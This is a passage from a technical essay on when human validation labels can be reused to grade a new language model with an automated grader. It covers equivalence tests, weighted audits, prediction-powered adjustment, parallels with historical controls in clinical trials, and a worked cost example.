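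With s at 0.34, this comes to about 395 labels for a tolerance of 5 points and about 100 for 10 points, since halving the tolerance quadruples the number of labels needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which uses equivalence tests to compare models before and after compression, uses 0.84 instead of 1.28. That would give 285 labels for the 5-point tolerance, but only a 60 percent chance of approval, because both tests have to succeed and each does so 80 percent of the time. The smaller sample is right for an evaluator who needs only one of the tests because they are worried only about overestimates, as when deciding whether a model passes a threshold.

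The table compares the t-test with the equivalence test for a tolerance of 5 points.

| Labels | t-test detects a 5-point bias | Equivalence test approves an unbiased map |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 0% |
| 100 | 31% | 0% |
| 200 | 55% | 34% |
| 400 | 84% | 81% |

With 100 labels, the 90 percent interval extends 5.6 points on either side of the mean, so it can't fit within the 5-point tolerance even if the mean residual is zero. Most of the range Landesberg and Narayan recommend is therefore enough to catch a serious failure but not to establish that a map is accurate to 5 points.

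*AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, found a similar need for large samples in simulations. When a model was truly equal to the humans, the equivalence version of the test approved it only 7 percent of the time with 100 items, 36 percent with 200 and 52 percent with 300.

These figures are for a map with no bias. If the map is off by 2 points, an 80 percent chance of approval requires about 790 labels instead of 395. For the persuasive model, whose true mean residual is 3.2 points, it requires about 2,500. With that many labels, it would be simpler to estimate the model's accuracy directly from them, since a random sample of just 400 gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

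### Errors that cancel out

Even a map that passes an equivalence test may have large errors that cancel in the mean. To look for them, Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting the labeled answers into ten bands by score and checking the mean residual in each.

A pass/fail grader has only two bands. In the sample of 200, the map predicts that 85.7 percent of the passed answers are right, and 86 percent are. It predicts that 10.5 percent of the failed answers are right, but 22 percent are. An evaluator who looked only at the passed answers would think nothing had changed. A better model raises the share of passed answers that are right, a more lenient grader lowers it, and here the two effects almost cancel.

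Grouping the answers by human label shows the change much more clearly. The grader marked 39 of the 60 wrong answers as wrong, a specificity of 0.65, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.53 to 0.77. The old value of 0.85 is well outside that interval.

The evaluator should also check subgroups that matter for the decision or relate to a known weakness of the grader. For example, the map's 5.3-point underestimate for fully explained answers is just outside the tolerance. This matters if the evaluator publishes separate scores for short and long answers.

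Small samples limit these checks. If 200 labels are split into ten bands of 20, a bias in one band must be about 21 points for a test to detect it 80 percent of the time. Even if there is no bias, the chance that at least one of the ten bands crosses a 5 percent significance threshold is 40 percent. Two to four groups, chosen before labeling, are more realistic. A surprising result in any other group is a reason to label more outputs from that group before treating the result as a finding.

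### Finding enough wrong answers

An evaluator who reuses error rates may want to check specificity separately, which takes more labels as models improve. If the true specificity is 0.85, estimating it to within 10 points requires about 49 wrong answers. To include that many, a random sample would need about 163 labels if the model is right 70 percent of the time, 490 if it is right 90 percent of the time, and 980 if it is right 95 percent of the time.

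The shortage has little effect on the estimate of a strong model's accuracy, because that estimate depends only slightly on specificity. But it is a problem for someone who uses the grader to find failures.

An evaluator can find more wrong answers by labeling more of the answers that the grader failed, since most of those are wrong. Suppose the persuasive model has written 10,000 answers, the grader passed 7,490 of them, and the evaluator labels 100 passed answers and 100 failed ones. About 14 of the passed answers and 78 of the failed ones will be wrong, for a total of 92, compared with 60 in a plain random sample of 200.

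A simple count then gives a specificity of 78/92, or 0.85. This matches the old value, so the evaluator would conclude that the grader hadn't changed, but its specificity is really 0.65. The count is too high because the sample heavily overrepresents failed answers.

To correct for this, the evaluator weights each label by 1 divided by the answer's chance of selection. Each labeled pass represents 74.9 answers, and each labeled fail represents 25.1. This gives an estimate of about 1,050 wrong answers among the passes and 1,960 among the fails, so about 65 percent of the wrong answers (1,960 of 3,010) were among the fails. The documentation for *CJE* gives a similar example, in which an archive keeps 80 percent of positive cases and 20 percent of negative ones, so the weights are 1.25 and 5.

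The mean residual needs the same weights:

mean residual = (1/N) × sum of (residual / chance of selection)

where N is the number of new outputs and the sum is over the labeled ones. Every output must have some chance of selection, and the evaluator must know what it was.

Even with the right weights, labeling more failed answers barely helps in this example. The standard error of the specificity is 5.8 points, compared with 6.2 for a plain random sample of the same size. Most of the uncertainty comes from wrong answers that the grader passed, and the sample contains only 14 of them, each with a large weight.

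It is better to look for passed answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a second grader still has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 on the new answers, and its errors are independent of the first grader's. The evaluator can sort the answers into three groups:

| Group | Answers | Share wrong | Labels | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 5,954 | 3% | 80 | 74 |
| Only the first grader passes | 1,536 | 58% | 70 | 22 |
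| The first grader fails | 2,510 | 78% | 50 | 50 |

With the same 200 labels, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. A plain random sample would need more than 600 labels to match this. If both graders pass most of the new model's wrong answers, most of the advantage disappears. The weighted estimate is still valid in that case, as long as the evaluator has also sampled from the answers that both graders pass.

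### Stopping early

Testing repeatedly as labels arrive, in order to stop once the answer seems clear, increases the chance of a false alarm. When the map is unbiased, running an ordinary 5 percent test after 100, 200, 300 and 400 labels produces at least one false alarm about 13 percent of the time.

Stopping early only when the map looks bad can cause unnecessary labeling, but it can't increase the risk of approving a bad map. An evaluator can therefore label in batches and give up on reuse as soon as the results look hopeless, without making the final equivalence test stricter. This would save most of the labeling in a case like the unhelpful configuration.

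Stopping because the map looks good is riskier, because each extra look is another chance to approve a bad map by luck. A simple safeguard is to plan two looks and use a 95 percent interval at each instead of a 90 percent one, which keeps the total risk of a wrong approval at or below 5 percent. In the running example, the maximum number of labels then rises from 395 to about 485, and an unbiased map is approved at the halfway point only about a quarter of the time, so on average this takes more labels than a single test at the end. Testing by betting, described earlier for grader scores, allows a look after every label.

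### Checking whether the human standard has changed

The audit assumes that people today would label the old answers the same way people did before. That may not be true if the labelers are different, the instructions have changed, or people have come to expect more from AI models. Stricter labelers would lower the mean residual even if nothing about the new model or the grader would lower it. Landesberg and Narayan say a map can fail when the relationship between scores and labels changes over time, and suggest testing fresh batches periodically. But a batch of new answers can't show whether the people or the answers have changed.

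To separate these causes, the evaluator can mix some old answers from the validation set into the audit and have the same people label them again. The labelers shouldn't know which answers are old or what the earlier labels were. Mixing in old answers also makes it harder for them to guess which answers come from the new model.

Suppose the mean residual on the new answers is −6 points. If relabeling the old answers moves their mean residual from zero to −5 points, most of the apparent failure comes from a stricter labeling standard. The difference between the two means, −1 point, estimates how much worse the map does on the new model under the current standard. If the old answers still average zero after relabeling, the new model's outputs are more likely the cause.

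Individual labels will often differ even when the standard is the same, so the evaluator should look at the net change. If 12 answers go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right, the labels are noisy but no stricter. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives a formula for paired comparisons that applies here. When the net change is zero, the standard deviation of the differences is the square root of the share of labels that differ.

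This check can take as many labels as the audit. Suppose old and new labels differed on 24.4 percent of items, as the two physicians' labels did in *JHealthBench-L*. The standard deviation of the differences would be 0.49, and relabeling 100 old answers would reliably detect only a shift of about 14 points or more. Showing that the labeling standard had moved by less than 5 points would take more than 800 labels. If only 10 percent of the labels differed, for instance because each label was a consensus of several people, about 340 would be enough.

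A stricter standard can also affect the new answers more than the old ones. Suppose labelers have started to look up references, and only the new model invents them. Relabeling the old answers would hardly change their labels, so the evaluator would attribute the whole drop to the new model. Keeping the original written instructions, along with borderline examples and how people decided them, makes a change in standard easier to spot.

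## Deciding between reuse, correction and full relabeling

Once the signals are in, an evaluator with a new model and a set of old labels can do one of five things:

1. Reuse the old labels unchanged, and report the score that the calibration map or the Rogan-Gladen correction gives.
2. Adjust that score with audit labels, by adding the mean residual from the audit.
3. Relabel one stratum, meaning one recognizable group of answers, and keep the old labels for the rest.
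4. Relabel fully, by building a new human validation set from the new model's answers.
5. Report no absolute score. It may still be possible to rank models or describe failures.

Landesberg and Narayan say that if the map fails its audit, the evaluator should either recalibrate with labels for the new model or make no claim about the model's absolute level. They would let evaluators postpone the audit in low-stakes exploratory work, but they want one for deployment decisions, comparisons over time and comparisons with close results.

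The table extends this rule to the other signals. It combines the evidence from the earlier sections, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The rows are in the order an evaluator would normally check them.

| Situation | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's scores on the anchor set have moved by more than the usual noise | Restore the old grader, or run the new one over the whole validation set and start again | The stored error rates belong to a different grader, but the human labels are still good |
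| People now label the old answers differently, by more than the tolerance | Relabel fully | The old and new labels measure different things |
| The new model is nearly identical to a labeled one, and every signal is quiet | Reuse | The way the developer made the model is already strong evidence of transfer |
| No plausible error would change the decision, or a wrong decision would cost less than an audit | Reuse, and call the score provisional | Labels would cost more than they could save |
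| Neither exception applies, and there is no budget for labels | Report no absolute score | Nothing limits the error of the reused score |
| One group of new answers has few or no old labels, and the rest look familiar | Relabel that stratum, and audit a random sample of the rest | The old labels carry no information about the new group, and familiar-looking answers can still hide a conditional shift |
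| The model is different, the decision matters, and every signal is quiet | Audit, then adjust | A conditional shift can leave every label-free signal unchanged |
| The same, but a signal has crossed its threshold | Audit, sampling more heavily where the signal points, then adjust | The model may have improved, or the grader may be making new mistakes |
| After the audit, the adjusted score is precise enough | Report it, whether or not the audit approved reuse | The adjusted score doesn't depend on transfer |
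| After the audit, the margin is too wide | Label more answers, up to full relabeling | The grader adds too little, so the precision has to come from people |

In this table, label-free signals can trigger an audit in any situation, but they can help justify skipping one only when the new model is nearly identical to an old one or the stakes are low. "Nearly identical" means something like the same weights with a new random seed. Keeping the same name isn't enough to make an ordinary update qualify.

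The asymmetry exists because an audit costs much less than approving a bad model. Suppose a human label costs $8, so an audit of 200 labels costs $1,600, and approving a bad model would cost $100,000. The audit is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1.6 percent chance of preventing that mistake. In the earlier backtest example, a quiet signal raised the probability of transfer from 50 to 80 percent, which still leaves a 20 percent chance of failure. The audit would pay for itself if it prevented a bad approval in more than 8 percent of those failures.

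### An audit large enough to certify reuse makes reuse unnecessary

The main objection to reusing labels is that proving it safe costs as much as doing without it. The argument depends on prediction-powered inference, the method behind the "adjust" action:

adjusted score = average prediction over all new outputs + mean residual on the labeled ones

If people labeled a random sample of the new outputs, the sum is unbiased however bad the grader or the map may be. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the variance, which for N graded outputs and n labels is

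variance of the predictions / N + variance of the residuals / n

Grading is cheap, so N is usually large and the first part adds little to the standard error, which is then about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the residuals.

In the running example, the map estimated the persuasive model's accuracy at 66.8 percent, and the audit of 200 answers found a mean residual of +3.1 points. Adding the residual gives an adjusted score of 69.9 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of 5.1 points. This score is usable even though the same audit was inconclusive about whether the map transfers.

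Starting from the Rogan-Gladen correction gives almost the same estimate, 79.9 minus 10.0, or 69.9. But its residuals are more spread out, so the margin is 6.6 points, slightly worse than the 6.4 points from ignoring the grader and averaging the 200 human labels.

If the map passes an equivalence test, the evaluator already knows the mean residual to within the tolerance and can add it to the score. For a 5-point tolerance, the test needs 395 labels, and with that many the adjusted score has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.4 points. An evaluator who reuses the map unchanged accepts a bias of up to 5 points that the same labels could have removed.

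Fiedler makes a related point about sharing error rates between models. Evaluators need labels for each model to check whether the rates match, so sharing the rates saves less than expected.

The objection also applies to a smaller audit, because its labels are still more useful for adjusting the score than for deciding whether to trust the old score.

### How many labels a grader can replace

If people have to label the new model's answers anyway, the grader's job is to make those labels go further. The possible gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the human labels and the grader's verdicts on the new model's answers. With unlimited graded outputs, each human label is worth at most

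1 / (1 − ρ²)

plain labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail labels and verdicts, no unbiased method can do better unless it also uses information about the individual prompts.

They then show that this factor can't exceed two if the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model. The intuition is that a strong model makes so few mistakes that the grader's own mistakes obscure them. For example, if the model is wrong on 5 percent of answers and the grader on 10 percent, most of the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

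The grader in the running example saves less labeling as models improve, even if its sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.85. One label is worth up to 2.2 plain ones for a model that is right 70 percent of the time, 1.5 for a model that is right 90 percent of the time, and only 1.3 at 95 percent.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for real models on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, they replaced the answer key with another model's answers. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with experts' preferences. The factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above two for a model that was about 5 percent less accurate than its judge.

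The limit can be higher when grading is much easier than answering, for instance when the grader has a reference solution. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Sampling some groups more heavily than others can also help, although in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely improved on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two.

High agreement alone does not mean that a grader will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time and a grader passes a random 95 percent of its answers. The grader's verdicts match the correct ones on 90.5 percent of answers, and its pass rate equals the model's true accuracy. But the verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, so the grader saves no labels. Without labels for the new model, an evaluator also could not know that the pass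 rate was right.

Reused labels can appear to beat the limit because the Rogan-Gladen correction needs no new labels. The extra saving comes from assuming that the grader's error rates carry over to the new model, and the limit does not include that assumption.

#### Planning the number of labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same variance formula into a planning tool. The evaluator first works out how many labels would be enough without a grader, n\*, and then solves for the number needed with one. Rearranging Kim's equation gives

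n = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N/n\* − ρ²)

For example, if 200 plain labels would be enough and ρ² is 0.70, then 2,000 graded outputs reduce the number of labels needed to 65. More grading helps less and less, because n can never fall below n\* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

The formula requires a value of ρ² before the audit starts. An estimate from the old validation set may be wrong, because ρ² may not transfer either. In the running example, it is 0.56 on the old answers and 0.36 on the persuasive model's. With 10,000 graded outputs, an evaluator who wants the precision of 400 plain labels would plan for 178 labels using the old value, but would need 259. The 178 labels would give the precision of only about 277 plain labels. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range. Overestimating ρ² makes the interval wider than planned but, unlike a bad calibration map, doesn't shift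 the score.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Raw scores need correcting even when the grader agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

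### What old labels still save

Old labels remain useful in three ways, although each saving is smaller than it first appears.

The old labels supply the calibration map. A good map brings the predictions closer to the human labels, which shrinks the residuals and therefore the margin. For the persuasive model, adjusting the raw pass rate makes each new label worth 1.3 plain ones, and adjusting the map's estimate makes it worth 1.55. But the weight given to a pass/fail verdict can also be estimated from the audit labels, which makes each new label worth at most 1.57 plain ones. The old map is most useful when the audit is small or the map has many parts, such as separate curves for short and long answers. Even then, a simple map fitted to new labels may be better, as Afrin and Shihab found with 16 labels.

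Old labels can also serve a family of similar models. Landesberg and Narayan report cutting costs 14-fold for five configurations while ranking 99 percent of pairs correctly. They assume that a reference label costs 16 units and a grade costs 1, so labeling every answer costs 80 units per prompt, while grading every answer and labeling 5 percent of one configuration's answers costs 5.8.

That comparison overstates the savings from reuse, because estimating five averages to within a few points takes far fewer than 24,805 labels. Labeling five percent of one configuration's answers takes about 248 labels, and auditing the other four configurations with 200 labels each brings the total to 1,048. Labeling 248 answers from each of the five would take 1,240, so reuse saves only 15 percent. The large savings come from models that can skip the audit. Fiedler likewise expects shared labels to reduce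 labeling in later evaluations, after an evaluator has shown that a particular grader's error rates are stable across a particular set of models.

The third possibility is to count the old labels as weaker evidence than new ones. Medical statisticians have studied this for decades.

### Historical controls in clinical trials

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a new treatment with a control group that doesn't. Earlier trials often included similar control groups, and reusing their results could make the new trial smaller or more precise. As with old labels, the difficulty is that today's patients may differ from earlier ones in ways nobody recorded.

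In *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, Viele, Berry and colleagues (2014) compare the main methods on one example. In an earlier trial, 65 of 100 control patients responded to treatment. The new trial has 200 control patients and 200 who receive the new drug. Its designers want at most a 2.5 percent chance of declaring a useless drug better.

Simply pooling the old and new controls works well if the true control rate today is between about 61 and 67 percent. In that range, pooling reduces false positives and makes real improvements easier to detect. Outside it, the results get worse quickly. If the control rate has risen to 80 percent, including the old patients lowers the estimate, which makes the new drug look better by comparison and raises the false-positive rate to nearly 20 percent.

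Running no control group and treating 65 percent as the known control rate is even riskier. If the true rate is only five points higher, at 70 percent, the false-positive rate exceeds 20 percent. This design is the closest parallel to reusing old labels without an audit.

#### Why a weak test pools wrongly

One safeguard, which statisticians call *test-then-pool*, is to test whether the old and new control groups differ and pool them only if the test finds no significant difference. With a 10 percent significance level, the trial pools the groups whenever between 109 and 149 of the 200 new controls respond.

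If the true rate is now 75 percent instead of 65, the test still pools about 40 percent of the time. It almost always detects very large changes, which limits the damage they do, but it often misses smaller changes that still matter. With 50 current patients instead of 200, it would pool roughly three quarters of the time. A single response can also determine whether the old data are used, since the rule ignores them at 108 responses and counts them in full at 109.

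Auditing a map with a t-test and reusing it if it passes is the same procedure as test-then-pool in clinical trials. A smaller audit is less likely to detect a bad map, so an evaluator who runs one is more likely to reuse a bad map. Viele and colleagues mention an equivalence test as an alternative, and *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* (2024) examines a design built on one. An equivalence test rightly requires evidence of similarity before old data are reused, but the design needs more patients.

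#### Discounting old data

A statistician can give old data partial weight instead of using all or none of it. A *power prior* with a weight of 0.4 counts the 100 earlier patients as 40. This reduces the error from a changed control rate, but the weight stays fixed however much the old and new data differ. Other methods use the current data to help set the weight. For example, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (2021) bases it on the probability that the old and new control groups are equivalent.

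A *hierarchical model* treats each trial's true rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates how much the rates vary. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010) uses this approach to show that old patients, however many there are, provide no more information than a certain number of new ones. That number is the variance within trials divided by the variance between them.

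The same reasoning applies to labels. If the map's mean residual typically varies by τ from one model to the next, the old labels are worth at most (s/τ)² new ones, however many answers the validation set holds. With s at 36.8 points, as in the audit, that limit is 54 labels if τ is 5 points and about 340 if τ is 2 points.

The evaluator shrinks the audit's mean residual toward zero by multiplying it by n / (n + 54). With 200 labels, the residual falls from +3.1 to +2.4 points, the score becomes 69 percent, and the margin falls from 5.1 to 4.5 points. This modest gain depends on a good estimate of τ. If this model is unlike the earlier ones, the shrinkage introduces a bias that the margin doesn't include.

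A *robust* prior guards against that by mixing the prior based on old trials with a vague one, which gets more weight when the old trials conflict with the current data. Chiam, König and Posch (2026) found in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* that neither this method nor test-then-pool strictly controls the false-positive rate.

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that, in many standard settings, no method can use external data to gain power while keeping the false-positive rate within its limit. One of its examples is a trial with 40 children that tests whether the response rate exceeds 20 percent. Requiring 13 responses keeps the false-positive rate below 5 percent. Suppose that 12 of 40 adults responded to the same drug. However the statistician uses the adult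 data, the result is still a rule about how many children must respond. A rule that requires 13 is the same as before, and lowering the requirement to 12 raises the false-positive rate to almost 9 percent.

This is the clinical counterpart of the objection to certifying reuse. An evaluator who insists on a strict error limit for every conceivable new model can't use old labels to lower the bar for approval. To benefit from them, the evaluator has to assume something about how much models differ and accept more errors if that assumption is wrong. The evaluator can still use the old labels to find a better map, because the audit measures that map's errors on the new answers.

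#### Choosing the old data in advance

Chiam and colleagues also studied what happens when researchers choose old trials after seeing their results. If three trials have control-group rates of 15, 20 and 25 percent, dropping the last makes the others look more consistent but lowers the average from 20 to 17.5 percent. In simulated trials with 60 patients, two such selection rules biased the estimated treatment effect by about 2 to 3 percentage points under test-then-pool. The bias arose even when the old and new patients came from the same population.

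An evaluator could make the same mistake by leaving out an earlier model because the grader did unusually badly on it. Evaluators should therefore choose the old labels and the rule for discounting them before seeing any results. According to a summary of the FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), drug companies should likewise specify and justify the prior in advance and show, generally by simulation, how the design would perform. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) considers these requirements more important than the FDA's openness to Bayesian methods.

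### Backtesting the triggers

Evaluators can run a similar check with past models instead of simulated patients. The backtest described earlier checks a single signal. To test the whole decision rule, the evaluator should imitate the real decision as closely as possible:

1. Take the labeled models in order of release, and for each one use only the labels and thresholds that would have existed at the time.
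2. Run every trigger with as many outputs as a real evaluation would have.
3. Apply the whole decision rule, and record how many labels it would have used and how wrong the final score would have been.
4. Set the thresholds on the earlier releases and test them on the later ones. Thresholds chosen on the same models that test them will look too good.

With 200 labels per model, the mean residual has a 95 percent margin of error of about 5 points, which is as large as the tolerance. For many past models, it will therefore be unclear whether reuse would have worked, and it is better to mark them as unclear than to force them into the successes or failures.

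The evaluator can estimate τ from the same data by removing the variation that comes from sampling. Suppose the mean residuals of past models have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.4. Then τ is √(5.5² − 2.4²), or about 5 points. With only five or six models, this estimate is very rough, so the evaluator should also try larger values of τ.

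#### How false alarms accumulate

Watching more triggers raises the chance of a false alarm. If four independent triggers each have a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per release is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. Over six releases in a year, that chance rises to about 71 percent.

Dividing the significance threshold by four brings the false-alarm rate for one release back to 5 percent. But a trigger that had an 80 percent chance of detecting a certain shift would then have only a 62 percent chance, which is usually not worthwhile when missing a shift can lead to a wrong decision.

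Real triggers also aren't independent. Longer answers can shift the embeddings, raise the grader's scores and make the graders disagree at the same time, so false alarms tend to coincide and the chance of at least one is below 18.5 percent. Misses coincide too, which is more dangerous. Three independent triggers that each missed 40 percent of failures would together miss only 6 percent, but if the failures are invented references that look real, all three triggers could miss the same ones, and the joint miss rate could be close to 40 percent. The evaluator should therefore measure how often *any* trigger goes off, both for past models where reuse worked and for those where it failed, instead of multiplying the separate rates.

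### A worked case

Suppose the evaluator in the running example will approve the persuasive model if the lower end of the 95 percent interval for its accuracy reaches 75 percent. The tolerance is 5 points. The old validation set has 500 right and 500 wrong answers. A human label costs $8 and a grader's verdict costs 2 cents. The evaluator fixes all the thresholds and the number of audit labels before seeing any results.

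Two graders re-mark 200 of the old answers for $8. Their new verdicts match the stored ones apart from the usual noise, so neither grader has changed.

The first grader marks 10,000 new answers for $200 and passes 74.9 percent, compared with 52.5 percent of the old ones, which crosses the threshold. With the old error rates, the corrected accuracy is 80 percent and the interval starts at 77 percent, so reuse would mean approval. The calibration map gives 67 percent, which would mean rejection. The decision therefore depends on whether the old error rates or the calibration map still holds for the new model.

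In embedding space, the new answers are 0.57 from the old ones, a greater distance than for any earlier pair of models where reuse worked. Many more of the new answers contain full explanations. Embedding them costs less than a dollar.

For another $200, the second grader marks the same 10,000 answers. The first grader alone passes 15.4 percent of them, and the second alone passes 8.0 percent. Both figures were 10.9 percent on the old answers, so the first grader has apparently become more lenient on the new ones, or the second stricter.

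Three triggers have gone off, and the decision matters, so the table calls for an audit that samples more heavily where the graders disagree. People label 200 of the new answers in three groups:

| Group | Share of all answers | Labels | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 59.5% | 80 | 78 |
| Only the first grader passes | 15.4% | 70 | 29 |
| The first grader fails | 25.1% | 50 | 11 |

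The same people also relabel 100 old answers. Five labels change from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, so there is no sign of a stricter or more lenient standard, although a shift of up to about 6 points could go undetected in a sample this small.

Weighting each group by its share gives an accuracy of

0.595 × 78/80 + 0.154 × 29/70 + 0.251 × 11/50 = 0.70

with a 95 percent margin of about 4 points. The whole interval, from 66 to 74 percent, lies below the bar. The labels also reveal the fall in the first grader's specificity.

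The evaluator rejects the model and publishes the adjusted score of 70 percent. In total, the work took 300 human labels and cost about $2,810, of which $2,400 went to the labelers.

Each alternative would have been worse. Reusing the old error rates would have cost about $200 but led to the wrong decision. A plain random sample with the same precision would have needed about 500 new labels, or $4,000, not counting the cost of checking the old labels. Certifying the calibration map would have taken about 2,500 labels, or $20,000.

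Combined with the graders' verdicts, the 200 new labels gave as precise an estimate as 500 labels would have alone. This exceeds Dorner and colleagues' limit of a factor of two, which doesn't apply here because grading was easier than answering. If an answer counted as right only when both graders passed it, the result would match the human label 86 percent of the time, while the model is right only 70 percent of the time. The same graders would save far fewer labels for a model that is right 95 percent of the time.

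The evaluator then adds the new labels to the validation set, along with the model's name and each answer's chance of selection. If the developer releases a minor update, those labels will be a much better starting point than the old ones. The evaluator also adds this case to the backtest, as one in which reusing the error rates failed at a distance of 0.57.
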